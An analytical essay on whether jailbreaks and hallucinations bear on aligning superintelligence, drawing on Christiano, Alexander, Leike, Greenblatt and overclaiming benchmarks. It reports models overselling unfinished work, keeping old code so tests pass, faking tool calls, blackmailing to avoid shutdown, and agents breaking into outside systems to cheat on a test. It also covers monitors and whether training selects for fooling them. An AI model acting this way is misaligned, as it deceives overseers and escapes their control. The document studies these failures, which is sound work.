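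Christiano separates alignment from the choice of what a model should refuse. One developer might allow sexual content and another forbid it, and their models could be equally well aligned. A jailbreak that makes a model break its developer's rule is an alignment failure whatever the rule is, but a model that refuses more requests is not necessarily better aligned. Christiano put the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction at about 10–20%, and he worried that people annoyed by overcautious chatbots would turn against the research meant to prevent it. One commenter on his post already thought that alignment had become "forcing AI to express the correct politics".

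A stronger argument for treating these as separate problems is that hallucinations come from missing knowledge and jailbreaks from misuse, so neither shows that a model has goals of its own. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports the point about hallucinations by classifying a false statement that the system assesses to be true as incompetence, not dishonesty. OpenAI took a similar view of jailbreaks when it listed misuse separately from superintelligence alignment.

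This argument is convincing about goals, since the harmful aim in a jailbreak comes from the user. But missing knowledge doesn't explain why a model answers anyway. Nguyen and colleagues found that models often answer questions despite internal signs that the questions are unanswerable. Also, not all developers separate misuse from alignment. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* counts cooperation with a user's misuse as misaligned behaviour, alongside deception.

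Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that his team had to distinguish a model that truly wants to help from one that only pretends to while people are watching. If a sincere model and a pretender would each pass a jailbreak test 99% of the time, a pass doesn't help the developer tell which one they have built, however difficult the test is. Leike therefore wanted other kinds of evidence, such as the model's internal workings and whether its statements were consistent across situations.

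### The case for continuity

Shortly after ChatGPT's release, Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that these failures belong to the same problem as aligning superintelligence. OpenAI had worked hard to stop the model from saying offensive things, but users got it to say them anyway. His argument did not depend on how much the offensive remarks mattered. He would have been less worried if AI researchers had a better technique ready for future systems that might run vital infrastructure, but those he had talked to admitted they did not.

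Alexander explained made-up answers as a conflict between training goals. Raters want answers that sound helpful, are true and don't offend. When the model doesn't know the answer, it can't both sound helpful and tell the truth, so it makes up something that sounds helpful. Penalising one kind of failure can therefore produce more of another. Alexander also cited an experiment in which Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, needed about 6,000 examples of failures to halve the failure rate of a story-writing model. If every further halving took another 6,000, 60,000 examples would cut the rate by a factor of about 1,000 but never reach zero.

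Alexander expected OpenAI to solve its immediate problem well enough that only "Mossad and a few obsessives" could break its models, and he predicted fairly well how much harder jailbreaking would become. But he argued that fixing failures as users find them would stop working once a single failure could be disastrous, or once a model behaved well only while people were watching. By his argument, failing to control a chatbot is a bad sign for controlling stronger systems, but succeeding would not show that the same approach will keep working.

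Leike also saw a connection, although he left fixing jailbreaks to the product teams. InstructGPT's training data was almost entirely in English, yet the model followed instructions in German. But GPT-4's refusal training did not extend to some simple jailbreak prompts. Wiblin suggested that a model might have learned not to help people commit crimes "unless you're in a play". Leike thought researchers should be able to explain why instruction-following generalized to German but refusal did not generalize to those prompts.

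He expected the same puzzle with more capable systems. RLHF penalises the mistakes that people notice. A model trained this way could learn not to write bugs, or only not to write bugs that people find, and both lessons fit the training data equally well. Jailbreaks are useful here because they already show a model learning something different from what researchers intended.

The argument that hallucinations belong to the same problem as aligning superintelligence is that saying "I don't know" is a first test of honesty. Christiano was particularly interested in training models to be honest, which he expected to become harder and more important once people could no longer check what the models said. Anthropic's definition of honesty includes not guessing when confidence is low, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. *On the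 Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) also treats declining to answer when unsure as part of honesty.

When a model is asked for a birthday it doesn't know, admitting that is less satisfying than giving a false date. This is about the simplest case in which honesty is less satisfying, and developers can check the reply. If training can't make a model honest there, it is hard to see why it would do so where nobody can check. But a model trained with a scoring rule for factual questions could learn when to say it doesn't know without becoming more honest about anything else.

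### Greenblatt and Leike on the models of 2026

Other current failures may now matter more for aligning superintelligence than jailbreaks and hallucinations do. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argued that models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He based this mostly on using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult tasks.

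In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that its operations could be interrupted. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It presented this as an "additive approach" that kept the program compatible with older code. When he asked directly whether it had done the restructuring, it said it had not. ChatGPT, by contrast, had insisted that the *Varghese* decision was real.

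This is not a jailbreak, because nobody is trying to get the model to misbehave. It also differs from a typical hallucination, because the evidence against the claim is in the model's record of its work. Greenblatt thinks training rewards work that looks successful on tasks that are hard to grade, much as Kalai and colleagues think tests reward guessing. He doesn't think the models have coherent goals of their own.

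He considers the problem serious because developers plan to hand much of their alignment research to AI models. That research is hard to check, so a model could make poor work look good without anyone noticing. He gave a 70% chance that the specific behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar problems to persist on the tasks that are hardest to check.

Greenblatt was describing his own experience with tasks near the limit of what the models could do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested his claim more systematically. Its test, OverclaimBench, had 12 models review collections of files small enough for each model to read in full. It counted a file as opened if the model saw even one line found only in that file.

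The models left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading, because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. When a model falsely claimed to have read everything, it missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% when it had opened every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

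The figure is lower in real use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding models had written for developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim about the work in 37% of them.

Leike, by then at Anthropic, had been more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026 with the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". His main evidence came from automated audits, in which one AI model puts another in a scenario, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make it misbehave. A third model judges the result. Opus 4.5 did much better than Anthropic's models from six months earlier. Earlier models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added fairly simple training data against such behaviour, and Leike reported that its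 rate fell to essentially zero.

Greenblatt's complaints include Opus 4.5, which Leike praised. Both could be right, because the audits try to provoke serious misconduct, while Greenblatt saw models oversell their work during long, legitimate jobs. He also suspects that developers improve scores on existing measures more than they improve behaviour elsewhere. Leike calls the audits "very imperfect" but considers them the best measure available.

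They disagree less about what remains to be done. Leike wrote that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can understand what the models produce, and that his team had made little progress on hard tasks without clear answers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes both men as thinking the problem is solvable but not solved.

Leike still plans, as he did at OpenAI, to automate alignment research. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2026* (2026), Alexander called this the best hope. But he said it assumes that current alignment is "deep rather than shallow", and that some models will be simple enough to align fully yet smart enough to do the research. Greenblatt's evidence challenges the first assumption, since a model that oversells its programming work might also oversell a safety result.

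Later events at OpenAI also count against Leike's optimism. In July, OpenAI agents that were meant to run in isolation broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR that found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In August, Sam Altman said in an interview quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Leike's evidence came mainly from Anthropic's released models, so it may not apply to models in training at other companies.

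### Whether methods carry over

Stephen Casper replied to Christiano in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term* that he could hardly imagine making current AI applications go very well without developing tools that would help with more dangerous systems. Reliable self-driving cars, for example, would need ways to detect and handle unfamiliar situations. This was an expectation, and there is now some evidence to compare it with.

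Methods for detecting bad behaviour seem to carry over fairly well. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described a system for monitoring its own models, in which classifiers read a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more capable automated investigators. The design closely resembles Anthropic's latest two-stage defence against jailbreaks. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run those models, but Mowshowitz's account gives no figures for how much misbehaviour it catches.

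The threat is different, though, because training can change how the model thinks and a user who attacks a classifier can't. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked whether stopping the runs that the monitor flags would gradually select for models better at fooling it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that the company was trying to be careful about this and still had many details to work out.

Fact-checking methods also work on coding models' reports of their own work. Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks the claims in such a report against the record of the work, much as FActScore checks claims in biographies. It scored 93% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, about 13 percentage points higher than the same underlying model scored when simply asked to find false claims. This suggests that knowing the common types of false report helps.

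There is less evidence that training carries over. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks then misbehaved more widely. Standard safety training removed the wider misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not when the models worked as agents. OpenAI tried to stop o3 from making false claims about its own actions by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure, which is much like rewarding "I don't know". But the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. OpenAI may not have trained them in the same way, so this is only weak evidence that the method's effect doesn't last.

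All of this evidence concerns today's models. Nobody can yet test whether any of these methods would work on a system whose output people cannot understand.

### Whether a model that hallucinates less is more honest about its work

A model can become more accurate without becoming more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compared what models said under pressure with what they otherwise appeared to believe. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Findings on whether reasoning improves honesty are mixed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was honest 69% of the time with reasoning and 74% without it, whereas *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that reasoning makes models more honest.

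But accuracy is not the best measure of whether a model admits what it doesn't know. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding hallucination. The hallucination rate on that test is a closer match for OverclaimBench, because it covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, just as the rate of misleading reports covers only the reviews it doesn't complete. Figures for both are available for four models:

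| Model | Hallucination rate, AA-Omniscience | Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | at most 62% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.6% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 95% |

(The limit for Gemini 3.1 Pro follows from the 38-point fall in its rate from that of Gemini 3 Pro.)

Three of the models rank in the same order on both tests. Gemini doesn't fit that order, but its figure is less comparable because it refused three of the five OverclaimBench tasks. Four models, two of them from the same developer, are far too few to establish a connection, but the figures are consistent with a general tendency to cover up gaps.

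*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some evidence of a shared cause. It tested how often a model made unsupported positive claims before and after RLHF, both when the truth was unknown and when the model had been told the truth was negative. Claims in the first case resemble hallucinations, and claims in the second resemble lies. RLHF made such claims more common overall, and the increase was larger when the truth was unknown.

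Other evidence suggests that these failures are separate habits. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), some models tended to hallucinate on hard problems, while others tended to guess or deceive. Improvement on one test of honesty may not carry over to another. Citing Anthropic's system card, Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Yet on OverclaimBench, 40 of Fable 5's 100 runs ended in a misleading report. The tasks differed, so the OverclaimBench result doesn't show that Anthropic's figure is wrong.

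A direct test would train a model to abstain on factual questions and then check whether it also reported its own work more honestly. None of these studies ran such a test, so it is still unknown whether fixing hallucinations would reduce overselling.

### Better values or better filters

If more capable models are harder to jailbreak because training has made them less willing to do harm, that would be encouraging for superintelligence alignment. But the reason may instead be that classifiers block more attacks, in which case we would learn little about what the models would do without the classifiers.

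Some evidence suggests that more capable models have better values. Anthropic reports in its system card for Sonnet 5 that the model resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6, but is less aligned overall than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. The computer scientist Boaz Barak likewise writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable. He adds that vulnerability to attack, dishonesty and cheating on tasks remain unsolved problems.

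Capability alone is probably not the cause. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that larger models were more vulnerable to some computer-optimised attacks, although the effect was smaller for GPT models. When Conley and Chang tested models without a finished product's content filters, their multi-turn attacks succeeded far more often against Gemini 3 Pro than against Claude Opus 4.5. Since no such filters were in place, the gap probably comes from how the developers trained the models.

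Filters look more important for Anthropic's most recent gains. The company found that Mythos 5's overall level of misaligned behaviour, which includes cooperating with misuse, was similar to that of Opus 4.8. It expected the same of Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Yet 0DIN counted far fewer working jailbreaks for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8, although the suspension interrupted its testing. The most obvious difference between the two models' defences is Fable 5's much stricter classifiers. AISI's results also suggest that filters were responsible, since the time needed to find a jailbreak rose only for certain models and kinds of request, as one would expect from filters aimed at particular dangers.

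The next version shows how the two can diverge. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, reports that Mythos 5.1's relative weakness was cooperating with misuse and accepting claims of authorisation it could not verify, the kind of claim attackers in the Talos logs had relied on. Anthropic meanwhile widened the safety margin of its cybersecurity classifiers. It also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

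Mowshowitz argues that monitoring and security should only be a backup for alignment, because a sufficiently capable misaligned model will eventually find a way around them. Current evidence can't confirm this prediction about future systems. But if he is right, it matters whether models resist jailbreaks better because their values have improved or because their filters have. To find out, a developer could run the same jailbreaks on successive models with the classifiers switched off. Anthropic is well placed to do this, since it already offers versions of the same model with different safeguards.
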